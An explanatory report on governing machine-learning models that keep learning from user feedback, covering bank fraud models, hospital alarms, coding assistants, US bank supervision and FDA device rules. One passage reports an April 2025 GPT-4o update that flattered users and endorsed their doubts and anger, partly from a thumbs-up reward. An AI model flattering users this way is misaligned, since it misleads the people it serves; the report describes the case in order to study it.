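# Governing deployed models that keep learning from human feedback

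## How a deployed model learns from the people who use it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the program on examples. Often the training stops before release, and the model then stays the same until someone deliberately replaces it. This is called a locked model. A self-learning model is one that its developer updates repeatedly from data gathered in use, with or without a person approving each update. For example, the developer may record how people react to the model's outputs and train on those reactions, so that the model a bank uses today differs from the one it used last week.

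An inspector can examine a locked model once and know that customers or patients are getting the version that passed. The inspector can't know this about a self-learning model, because it may have changed by the next day.

A deployed model learns from people's reactions in a loop. The developer releases a version, which produces outputs such as fraud alerts, bedside alarms or suggested lines of code. People react to these outputs, and software records their reactions. A recorded reaction that later training uses is called a feedback signal. The developer converts these signals into training data, updates the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it, and the loop repeats. The feedback used to train each new version therefore covers only outputs that the previous version produced.

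Feedback signals enter training as labels or as rewards. A label is the answer a prediction model learns to reproduce for a given case. If an analyst marks a transaction as fraudulent, training pushes the model to score similar transactions as fraud. A reward is a score that training pushes a model to maximise, and it doesn't specify the right answer. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is better than showing nothing only when p is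 above 0.25. Training therefore makes the model favour edits that programmers accept, and one way it can do so is by making fewer suggestions. The Tab model that Cursor trained with a more elaborate reward of this kind made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

### A fraud model, a hospital alarm and an AI assistant

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes a fraud system based on the one their industrial partner runs. Simple rules block the most obviously fraudulent payment requests. A model then scores every transaction that got through, and analysts phone the cardholders about the riskiest ones and record each as "genuine" or "fraudulent". Those labels arrive the same day, but analysts can check only a few alerts daily. The bank has to wait for labels on the other transactions. A cardholder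 may spot a strange payment on a statement and dispute it. If nobody disputes a transaction within a set period, perhaps a month, the bank counts it as genuine, so it also counts unnoticed fraud as genuine.

Each day t, the model trained on everything known by the end of day t − 1 ranks that day's transactions. Analysts check the k highest-ranked and look through other recent transactions on the same cards, so they can return more than k labels. The next training set adds these labels and the delayed labels for all transactions from day t − δ, where δ is the waiting period. The model is usually retrained once, at the end of the day, when enough new labels have come in.

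TREWS is a hospital alarm system that monitors vital signs and test results and alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis, a syndrome in which inflammation throughout the body damages the organs. Clinicians can confirm each alert, dismiss it, or pause it until there is more information. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff at five hospitals evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This record of feedback is unusually rich, since users of most alert systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

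An alarm could learn from clinicians' confirmations and dismissals, but TREWS has not been documented doing so. Henry and colleagues write that its method learns from clinicians' behaviour over time, but they do not describe retraining it on those responses. The self-learning alarm is best treated as a realistic design rather than a description of TREWS.

A patient's actual outcome becomes known later than the user's click, and from a different source. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a score that predicts whether a patient on a general ward will be transferred to intensive care or die within 24 hours. That outcome is the reference standard, the best available way to establish the true answer for a case, and it takes up to a day to learn. Treatment can make the outcome harder to interpret because, as *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning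 Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* notes, an alert may prompt action for a patient who never develops the condition.

An AI assistant collects looser feedback, and far more of it. Users of a chat assistant press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A code editor records whether the programmer accepted an edit, and later whether the edit is still there. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta for training directly on implicit signals from users, because paid expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that feedback on an edit suggested by Composer, Cursor's coding agent, arrives in less than an hour. They expect the wait to lengthen as agents take on longer tasks and users judge whole outcomes. It may never become clear whether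 the assistant was right. An accepted edit can hide a bug that surfaces months later, and there is no reference standard for advice about a quarrel or a career.

### Ways of updating

Self-learning models differ first in how often they change. Some regulators forbid any change while a model is in use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's device regulator requires the algorithm to stay locked while a medical device is in service, and any change to the model must go through the regulator's process for software updates. Periodic retraining ranges from a hospital model that its developer updates once a year to the fraud model that is retrained every night. The most frequent change comes from continuous updating, where the weights change as new data arrive. Cursor comes close, releasing a new version of Composer as often as every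 five hours, but each version is separate and must pass a set of tests before release, so someone can still reject it.

How often a model changes is a separate question from who approves each change, though frequent updates push companies towards automation. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, distinguishes updates that software makes automatically from those that involve human review or decision. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that companies retrain and redeploy fraud models more often than their other models because fraudsters adapt, so the safety checks on each release need to be efficient and automated. These checks matter because an outage in a payment system can nearly halt a shop's revenue.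 Less frequent updates leave time for human review. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Before deciding whether to launch a candidate, the company ran automated tests, trials by in-house experts, safety checks and a comparison on a small group of users.

Updates can also go to all users or only to some. A bank might retrain its fraud model for one country, and a device maker might tune ventilator software to one hospital's patients. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Local updates can make a model fit its users better, but they give reviewers more models to check. After a year, twenty hospitals may be running twenty different models under one product name, and good results at one hospital are weak evidence about the others.

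An assistant's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed if it keeps a stored memory, such as notes from earlier sessions that it consults in later ones. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) presents a benchmark for this in agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks over many steps. Agents with frozen weights can become less reliable as their memory changes from session to session, for instance when it is compressed or revised, and the decline can be hard to notice because their replies are still well formed.

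### Why developers update

Data drift is a change in the cases a model handles that has causes outside the model, as when customers change their habits or fraudsters deliberately change their methods. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors on four successive periods. From the first period to the last, F1, a measure that combines the share of alerts that are really fraud with the share of frauds caught, fell by 24% to 30%. Retraining helped but did not stop the decline. In the last period, the best retrained detector had an F1 of 0.22, against 0.20 for the one that was not retrained. Part of the fall may not mean the detectors got worse, since the steepest drop came as the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%, and rarer fraud tends to lower F1 even when a detector is just as good at recognizing fraud. The detectors were also isolation forests, which look for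 unusual transactions and need no labels, so the experiment is evidence about how detectors age but provides little evidence about how far analysts' decisions can restore their performance.

In hospitals the decay seems gentler, though it depends on the measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts at triage, the first assessment in an emergency department, which patients the hospital will admit. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and run unchanged on data from 2018 to 2023. It still ranked patients well. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home, averaged 0.875, against 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every quarter gave no further improvement. But the average daily error in predicted beds rose from 0.04 on the training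 years, where any model performs best, to 7.42 on the later years.

A model that predicts admissions from a children's emergency department showed a similar weakness. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a typical gap between predicted and actual admission rates of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. On these figures, a hospital could go years without retraining if it only ranks patients by how likely they are to need a bed, but not if it uses the predictions to plan its beds.

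The broadest evidence comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, which paired four kinds of model with 32 datasets and found that quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. Data drift alone did not explain the decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading the 91% as a forecast for clinical tools, and treats retraining as one option once the cause of a problem is known. Finding the cause first seems right. If a hospital's new scanner produces faulty images, the scanner needs fixing, and retraining the model on those images would only teach it the fault.

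Developers also update because real users expose failures that tests miss. Makers of coding assistants train them in simulated programming environments, but, as Jackson and colleagues remark of Composer, simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The automated tests had generally looked good, and users in a small comparison had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched anyway. Two days after the rollout finished, the problem was plain, and the company began returning users to the earlier version. User feedback helped reveal the fault, but OpenAI suspects it was also part of the cause, because the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

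### Three questions for whoever governs the model

An update can help some people at the expense of others. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined a clinical model that raises alerts for the top 20% of hospital visits, and compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results. Among patients who were later admitted, the update flagged more of those with lab results. Among those without, the share flagged fell by 72% to 80% in all five racial groups, and from 6.3% to 0.7% for patients covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Keeping the old model intact and adding only a term for lab results did not prevent the harm. This version flagged 7.3% of admitted patients without labs, against 18.8% after ordinary retraining, because patients with labs moved above them in the ranking and the number of alerts was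 fixed.

Someone has to ask whether a model is fit for its use, whether the developer may change it, and, once it is running, whether it still works. These questions can come up years apart for a locked model, but all three come up every day for a bank's fraud model that retrains every night. The evidence on whether the model still works also arrives late. If the bank counts undisputed transactions as genuine only after a month, it will have deployed about thirty newer versions before it has a label for every transaction that a given version scored on its first day.

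## Supervising the bank and authorising the device

A bank can usually put a new fraud model into service without asking anyone outside the bank. Its supervisor, a public agency that checks whether banks operate safely and lawfully, examines how the bank manages all its models and may look at the fraud model months later or not at all. But a company that wants to sell a new sepsis alarm generally has to wait until a device regulator has reviewed that particular product and authorised it for a stated use.

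Bank supervisors approve only a few models. Regulators require banks to hold capital to absorb losses, and a bank needs approval to calculate that requirement with its own models. Most other models, including those for fraud, do not need approval.

Both arrangements have a weakness when the model keeps learning. Supervision carries over to each new version because it concerns the bank's methods, but it may mean that no one outside the bank tests any version. Authorisation brings in an outside reviewer, but only to assess the product at one point in time.

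### The American guidance on bank models

For fifteen years, US banks worked from SR 11-7, a guidance document on model risk. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. The guidance followed a financial crisis in which banks had relied on models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

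On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 1997 guide to credit scoring models, a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering, and its handbook on model risk.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 version did not include the word "complex". The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theories. In the fraud system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the guidance would cover the model that scores transactions but probably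 not the simple rules that block the most obvious fraud.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. Even a large bank need not treat all its models alike. It judges how material each model is by the model's purpose and how much of the business depends on it. The bank may do little more with an immaterial model than keep it on a list and watch whether it becomes more important.

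A bank also remains responsible for models it buys. Even if the seller keeps the code and data secret, the agencies consider it sound practice for the bank, or an outsider it hires, to validate the model and monitor its results.

The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Read with the footnote, the two versions mean much the same. An examiner can't fault a bank merely for skipping a step in the guidance, but can fault it for the resulting danger if it is serious enough.

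SR 11-7 was also guidance, though banks treated it as the standard. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act determines which documents an agency must send to Congress, and a document can be a rule under it without binding any bank.

### What an examiner can do about a badly managed model

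Since 2 November 2026, a regulation has fixed how serious the danger must be for the OCC and the FDIC to act. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, is likely to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A mere possibility of harm is not enough, nor is damage to the bank's reputation that doesn't affect its finances.

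A practice that meets this test can lead to an order to stop it, daily civil penalties if the bank acted recklessly or knowingly, and the loss of deposit insurance (Federal Register, 2026).

For lesser problems, examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct and report to its board. To issue one, they must show that material financial harm has happened or could reasonably be expected, or that the bank has broken a banking law. They can raise any weakness below that standard only as a "supervisory observation". Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) explains that an observation requires no plan of action and no report to the board.

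Suppose an examiner discovers that a bank has retrained its fraud model every night for a year and nobody has checked the new versions. The examiner can make a formal finding if they can reasonably expect this to cause material losses. If the probable losses are small compared with the bank's earnings, the examiner can only make an observation, even if the model is blocking the cards of thousands of honest customers. If the model's decisions break a banking law, however, the examiner can make a formal finding without showing financial harm. The agencies say they will do this only for substantive violations, such as those that form a pattern or require more than minimal compensation.

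The agencies lower the threshold for material harm as a bank's size, complexity and other risk factors increase, so a weakness that would lead to an observation at a community bank could lead to a formal finding at a large one.

Observations can still have consequences. Crowell & Moring note that examiners may use the underlying facts when rating a bank's management, and a poor rating can restrict the parent company's activities. The new rule also leaves other supervisors free to be stricter. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, though it has adopted similar standards through guidance, and state supervisors can still write formal findings about problems that a federal examiner would only note.

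### Arguments for and against the lighter approach

When it announced the August changes, the OCC (2026) reported that its head, Jonathan Gould, wants examiners to prioritise material financial risks and serious violations of law over concerns about policies, processes and documentation. Some commenters on the draft rule agreed. One said that a high percentage of supervisory findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time complying with examiners' demands. Another objected that formal findings had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private dealings with individual banks. The agencies cite the bank failures of March 2023 as evidence that supervisors should concentrate on financial risk. Depositors had pulled their money out of Silicon Valley Bank and other large banks with serious financial weaknesses.

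The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, asked the government for a risk-based approach that gives weight to both innovation and prudent controls (CBA 2025). Even American Banker's critical article accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, created uncertainty that slowed careful deployment. And if examiners mainly grade documentation, a bank with extensive documentation can pass even if its model is bad.

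Opponents of the rule argued that it would stop examiners from dealing with risks early, and that weak policies and procedures can be a warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match supervisors' experience. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that, since the rule came out, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the higher bar for criticism because it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

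The opponents have a good point about early warning for self-learning models. A fraud model's complete labels arrive late, so until losses show, records of who checked each version and what they found are some of the best evidence an examiner has. The new standard allows a formal finding before any loss occurs. But the examiner has to explain why a missing check could reasonably be expected to do material harm to the whole bank's finances, and a single fraud model at a very large bank may never do that much harm.

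### Generative AI in banks

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a conventional fraud model however often that model retrains. If the bank replaced it with a generative model that did the same job, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the new model might well be harder to check.

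Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads the exclusion as a sign that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, and argues that banks must still address its risks. American Banker's article is more critical, arguing that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but that removing it without a replacement creates a danger, particularly for agents that pass work to one another, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input.

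In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request would gather views and impose no rules. In mid-June, Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described it as a plan. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

In the meantime, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have been asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. They also ask how banks oversee suppliers and protect client data, how people supervise the systems, whether there is a "kill switch" to shut a system down, and what the bank would do if the system failed. One source said AI now comes up in every bank examination. The sources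 also said regulators were trying to understand what banks do and were not yet prescribing controls.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these conversations, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the current administration's term for AI in general, though the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and suggests classifying each use by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, more than by how technically sophisticated it is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

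Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the scope, frequency and independence of a bank's model checks may depend on how fast a system changes and whether it relies on continuously updated models. A bank may also treat feedback as data it needs to govern, along with prompts, outputs and logs. These are suggestions to examiners, and the framework sets no expectations for banks, so a bank can learn what an examiner may ask about its assistant but not which answers would be good enough.

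Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that states supervise about 79% of US banks, and that the state regulators' umbrella group has issued questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go further, while federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction by excluding agentic AI.

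### Britain and Canada

Neither the British nor the Canadian supervisor has excluded AI from its model guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) has been in effect since 17 May 2024. It is a supervisory statement, so it sets out what the authority expects of firms and complements existing binding requirements. It covers only those UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have approval to use internal models for their capital requirements. For these firms, the principles apply to every type of model that informs business decisions, whether built or bought, and whatever the technology. The fraud model is covered because the bank has an approved capital model. The authority also expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for the overall framework.

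Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027, after an 18-month transition. It too is a statement of expectations. OSFI's *Backgrounder* explains that it will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, though not to pension plans, and to all types of models, from traditional actuarial ones to AI. Institutions can apply its principles in proportion to their size, complexity and risk. From next May, a generative model could therefore come under the guideline at a bank in Toronto while the same model at a bank in New York stayed outside SR 26-2.

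### Authorising a medical device

The FDA's authority over software depends on what the maker intends it to do. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US law excludes software for hospital administration, keeping patient records or encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, if the health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that predicts how many beds a hospital will need may therefore not require authorisation, while one that warns of sepsis in a particular patient may.

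The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and has put most AI devices in the middle class. These usually reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance tests. For example, the maker of a new sepsis alarm might compare it with an earlier alarm, which is easier than proving the new alarm's value from scratch. If a low- or moderate-risk device is too novel for such a comparison, the maker can submit a De Novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

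The maker still has duties after authorisation. All devices are subject to general controls, which include registering the business, listing the device and reporting harmful events. Makers must also generally follow the FDA's quality system rules, which govern how a company designs and produces its devices. These rules require the company to control and document design changes, including those too small to need a new submission.

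The FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same in use. A maker that significantly changes a device generally needs a new 510(k) or, if the device has premarket approval, a supplement. The main exception is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets the FDA authorise specified future changes along with the device.

A manufacturer that releases a significant change to a device without the required submission violates the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which treats the changed device as adulterated and misbranded. The FDA often begins with a warning letter. If the company does not correct the violation, the government can ask a court to order the devices seized or forbid their sale, and the company may face financial penalties. The FDA can act before the altered alarm misses a patient, because selling it without authorisation is already a violation.

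### Generative AI in medical devices

A generative AI product needs authorisation like any other device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose that the law covers. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to an application from RecovryAI that patients use themselves. That status gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

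In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, discussed how to oversee generative AI devices throughout their life. In November 2025 it discussed those for mental health. Generative devices can perform differently from one setting to another, state falsehoods fluently and depend on training data that nobody outside the developer has seen. A chatbot can also talk about almost anything, which makes it hard to test against one stated use. Some people therefore propose regulating such products more like health professionals than like equipment, or giving other agencies some of the oversight.

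More broadly, people disagree about whether the FDA has the powers it needs for AI. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FDA identify legal changes that would help and report them to Congress. Congress has since asked the FDA to assess its powers to monitor AI devices after deployment, and in September 2025 the agency sought public comment on how to measure their performance in real use. Others think existing law is flexible enough, since the FDA can exempt some moderate-risk devices from notification, an option it had considered for several radiology products. The agency has also loosened its approach in some areas, including its guidance on wellness products and software that supports clinical decisions.

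Bank supervisors and the FDA thus apply opposite defaults to the same new technology. While the rules remain unsettled, a bank can deploy a generative assistant under its own controls, but a company must keep a generative medical device off the market until the FDA is satisfied. The FDA's default, however, depends on whether the maker intends the product for medical use. A doctor may ask a general-purpose assistant the same question about a patient that an authorised device would answer, but the assistant need not have been through device review if its maker never offered it for medical use.

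### Proof, publicity and penalties

Missing evidence therefore counts against a device maker but can help a bank. The maker of a sepsis alarm has to convince the FDA before selling it. A bank is already using its fraud model when the examiner arrives, and to issue a formal finding, the examiner must rely on objective facts and sound reasoning and share that basis with the bank. The bank also holds most of the evidence. Examiners can ask for it, but if the bank never tested last month's versions, there may be little to hand over.

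Bank and device regulation also differ in who must check a product that someone else built. The maker of a medical device answers to the FDA for its design, and a hospital can buy it knowing that the FDA has reviewed it. A bank that buys a fraud model has no such authorisation to rely on, so twenty banks with the same supplier may each have to examine the same product, perhaps without seeing its code.

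The public can see far more about devices than about banks' models. The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised, so a patient or a researcher can look up whether an alarm is on it. Banks commonly keep inventories of their models for their own use, and the information they exchange with examiners is largely confidential. The Consumer Bankers Association has asked the government to let banks share more of that information with the suppliers whose products examiners are asking about. In August 2026 the OCC made its manual on matters requiring attention public for the first time. Outsiders can now read the standard that examiners apply, but they generally can't find out which banks fell short of it unless the agency takes formal enforcement action.

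Suppose, finally, that the alarm's maker and the bank each release a significantly changed model without testing it, and nothing has yet gone wrong. If the alarm needed a new authorisation, its maker has already broken the law, and the FDA can act against the product. The bank has departed from non-binding guidance. Its federal examiner can require a correction only by showing that the failure to test could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or that the bank has broken some other law.

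## What human feedback measures and what it misses

Much of the evidence about whether a self-learning model works comes from its users' reactions, which also train its next version. But a reaction shows what someone did, which may not match the facts of the case. A nurse may dismiss a sepsis alert because the patient is well or because a doctor is already treating the infection, and the software stores the same click in both cases.

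Many of the mistakes people make in their feedback lean in one direction, so they don't average out over thousands of cases as random mistakes mostly would. With more feedback, the model only learns these mistakes more thoroughly.

### Cases that never get an answer

A lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for their hearing only if the judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because someone chose them, perhaps for reasons that were never recorded.

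Suppose a lender approves self-employed applicants only if they bring a convincing business plan, but keeps no record of the plans. Its data will show that self-employed borrowers repay well. A model trained on these data may approve self-employed people who have no plan, and the lender would be unable to see this risk from the data.

The paper's solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90, so they remove the 20 that the model scores as riskiest and compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. If fewer of the model's 70 failed to appear, the model chose better. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, and it can't test a model on people whom even the lenient judge would detain.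 It also can't help a bank that puts every application through one model with one cut-off, because none of the bank's decisions are made more leniently than the rest.

Another common remedy is reweighting, which gives more influence to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. One reason is that a lender may reject every applicant of a certain kind, leaving no labelled cases of that kind to reweight.

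Missing answers distort tests as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that system is meant to improve.

### What fraud analysts' labels are good for

A bank is better placed than a lender, because it eventually gets some kind of answer for every card payment. In the meantime it has only its analysts' labels, which come from cards that the model flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how well a model can learn from them. They used more than 75 million online card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that analysts could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. Each model chose its own alerts and received labels for those cards. These are the results for 2014–15:

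| What the model learned from | Share of alerts that were fraud | AUROC over all transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' labels and delayed labels, in two models whose scores are averaged | 77% | 0.94 |
| Analysts' labels only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Every transaction of the past week, correctly labelled at once (an unattainable ideal) | 63% | 0.96 |
| Analysts' labels and delayed labels, pooled in one model | 61% | 0.91 |
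| Delayed labels only | 57% | 0.94 |

The model trained only on analysts' labels chose alerts well, but it was the worst at ranking transactions overall. Its training cases were nearly all suspicious, so it learned to separate fraud from payments that merely look like fraud and had few examples of ordinary shopping. Combining the analysts' labels with the delayed labels lost most of the benefit, because the delayed labels are far more numerous.

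Analysts' labels are thus good training data for choosing future alerts, but not for anything broader. If the bank used the same score to set spending limits for all its customers, it would be relying on labels for a small and unusual group of them.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried reweighting the analysts' labels to make them resemble all transactions. The share of alerts that were fraud fell from 73% to 68%, and from 73% to 59% in the 2013 data. They used a different version of the learning algorithm for this test, which may explain part of the fall. They also argue, convincingly, that the correction reduces the influence of the cases that most resemble fraud, because analysts are more likely to check payments that look riskier. The same correction worked when they drew the labelled cases at random from payments above €500.

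The bank could have analysts check some payments at random. But with fraud at 0.2%, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days, while 37 of the 100 cards that the best model in the table sent to analysts each day were fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments just for the information. Still, a few random checks a day seem worthwhile, because only they show what the model is missing. Without them, the bank will train and test the next model on records that count unnoticed frauds as genuine.

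### Answers that come late

The table also shows roughly how much waiting for labels matters. The ideal model and the model trained on delayed labels both learned from about a week of fully labelled transactions, but the delayed labels were a week older. Using the older labels lowered the share of alerts that were fraud from 63% to 57%, and from 58% to 50% in the 2013 data.

A bank can shorten the wait by counting undisputed payments as genuine sooner, but then it will mislabel more frauds that cardholders haven't noticed yet. Early disputes are probably not typical either. A cardholder is likely to dispute a large payment to a foreign shop within days, but may never notice a small monthly charge.

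Analysts' labels partly make up for the delay because they are recent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested this by joining non-consecutive months of data, so that the pattern of payments changed abruptly. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for a model trained only on delayed labels, and by 7.7% when that model was combined with one trained on analysts' feedback. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) also combines these two kinds of model, and describes the feedback as very important for keeping up with change.

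Outcomes take longer to appear in medicine. If a doctor overlooks a growth in the bowel, the patient may develop cancer years later, and by then the developer may have replaced the model used in the examination many times. A developer who wants to update a model every month has to use quicker signals, and the quickest is usually whether the clinician agreed with the model.

### People who follow the model

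A person's agreement with a model is good evidence only if they would have reached the same view without it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it.

Suppose 40% of an alarm's alerts are correct, and clinicians who examine the patient confirm 90% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones. They will confirm 48% of all alerts, and three-quarters of those confirmations will be right. If they instead confirm half the alerts without examining the patient and examine the rest as before, they will confirm 74% of alerts, and only about half of those confirmations will be right. The alarm's approval rate rises even though the alarm is no better, and its training labels become much worse.

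This affects a label less when the person also consults independent evidence. In the fraud system, analysts see the model's score, which could sway them, but they also phone the cardholder, who usually knows whether they made the payment. A clinician who confirms an alert from the same vital signs that triggered it adds much less information.

People may also lose some of their own skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths. The study compared only examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that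 can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but others may remain. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much doctors find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation could also explain the result.

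A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, as a stand-in for adenomas. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between 31.9% and 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

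The Norwegian trial should count for more because it was prospective and larger, but it isn't conclusive. Among its experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was gone were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and people may pay less attention when they still have help some of the time than when they have lost it permanently. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, says in Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

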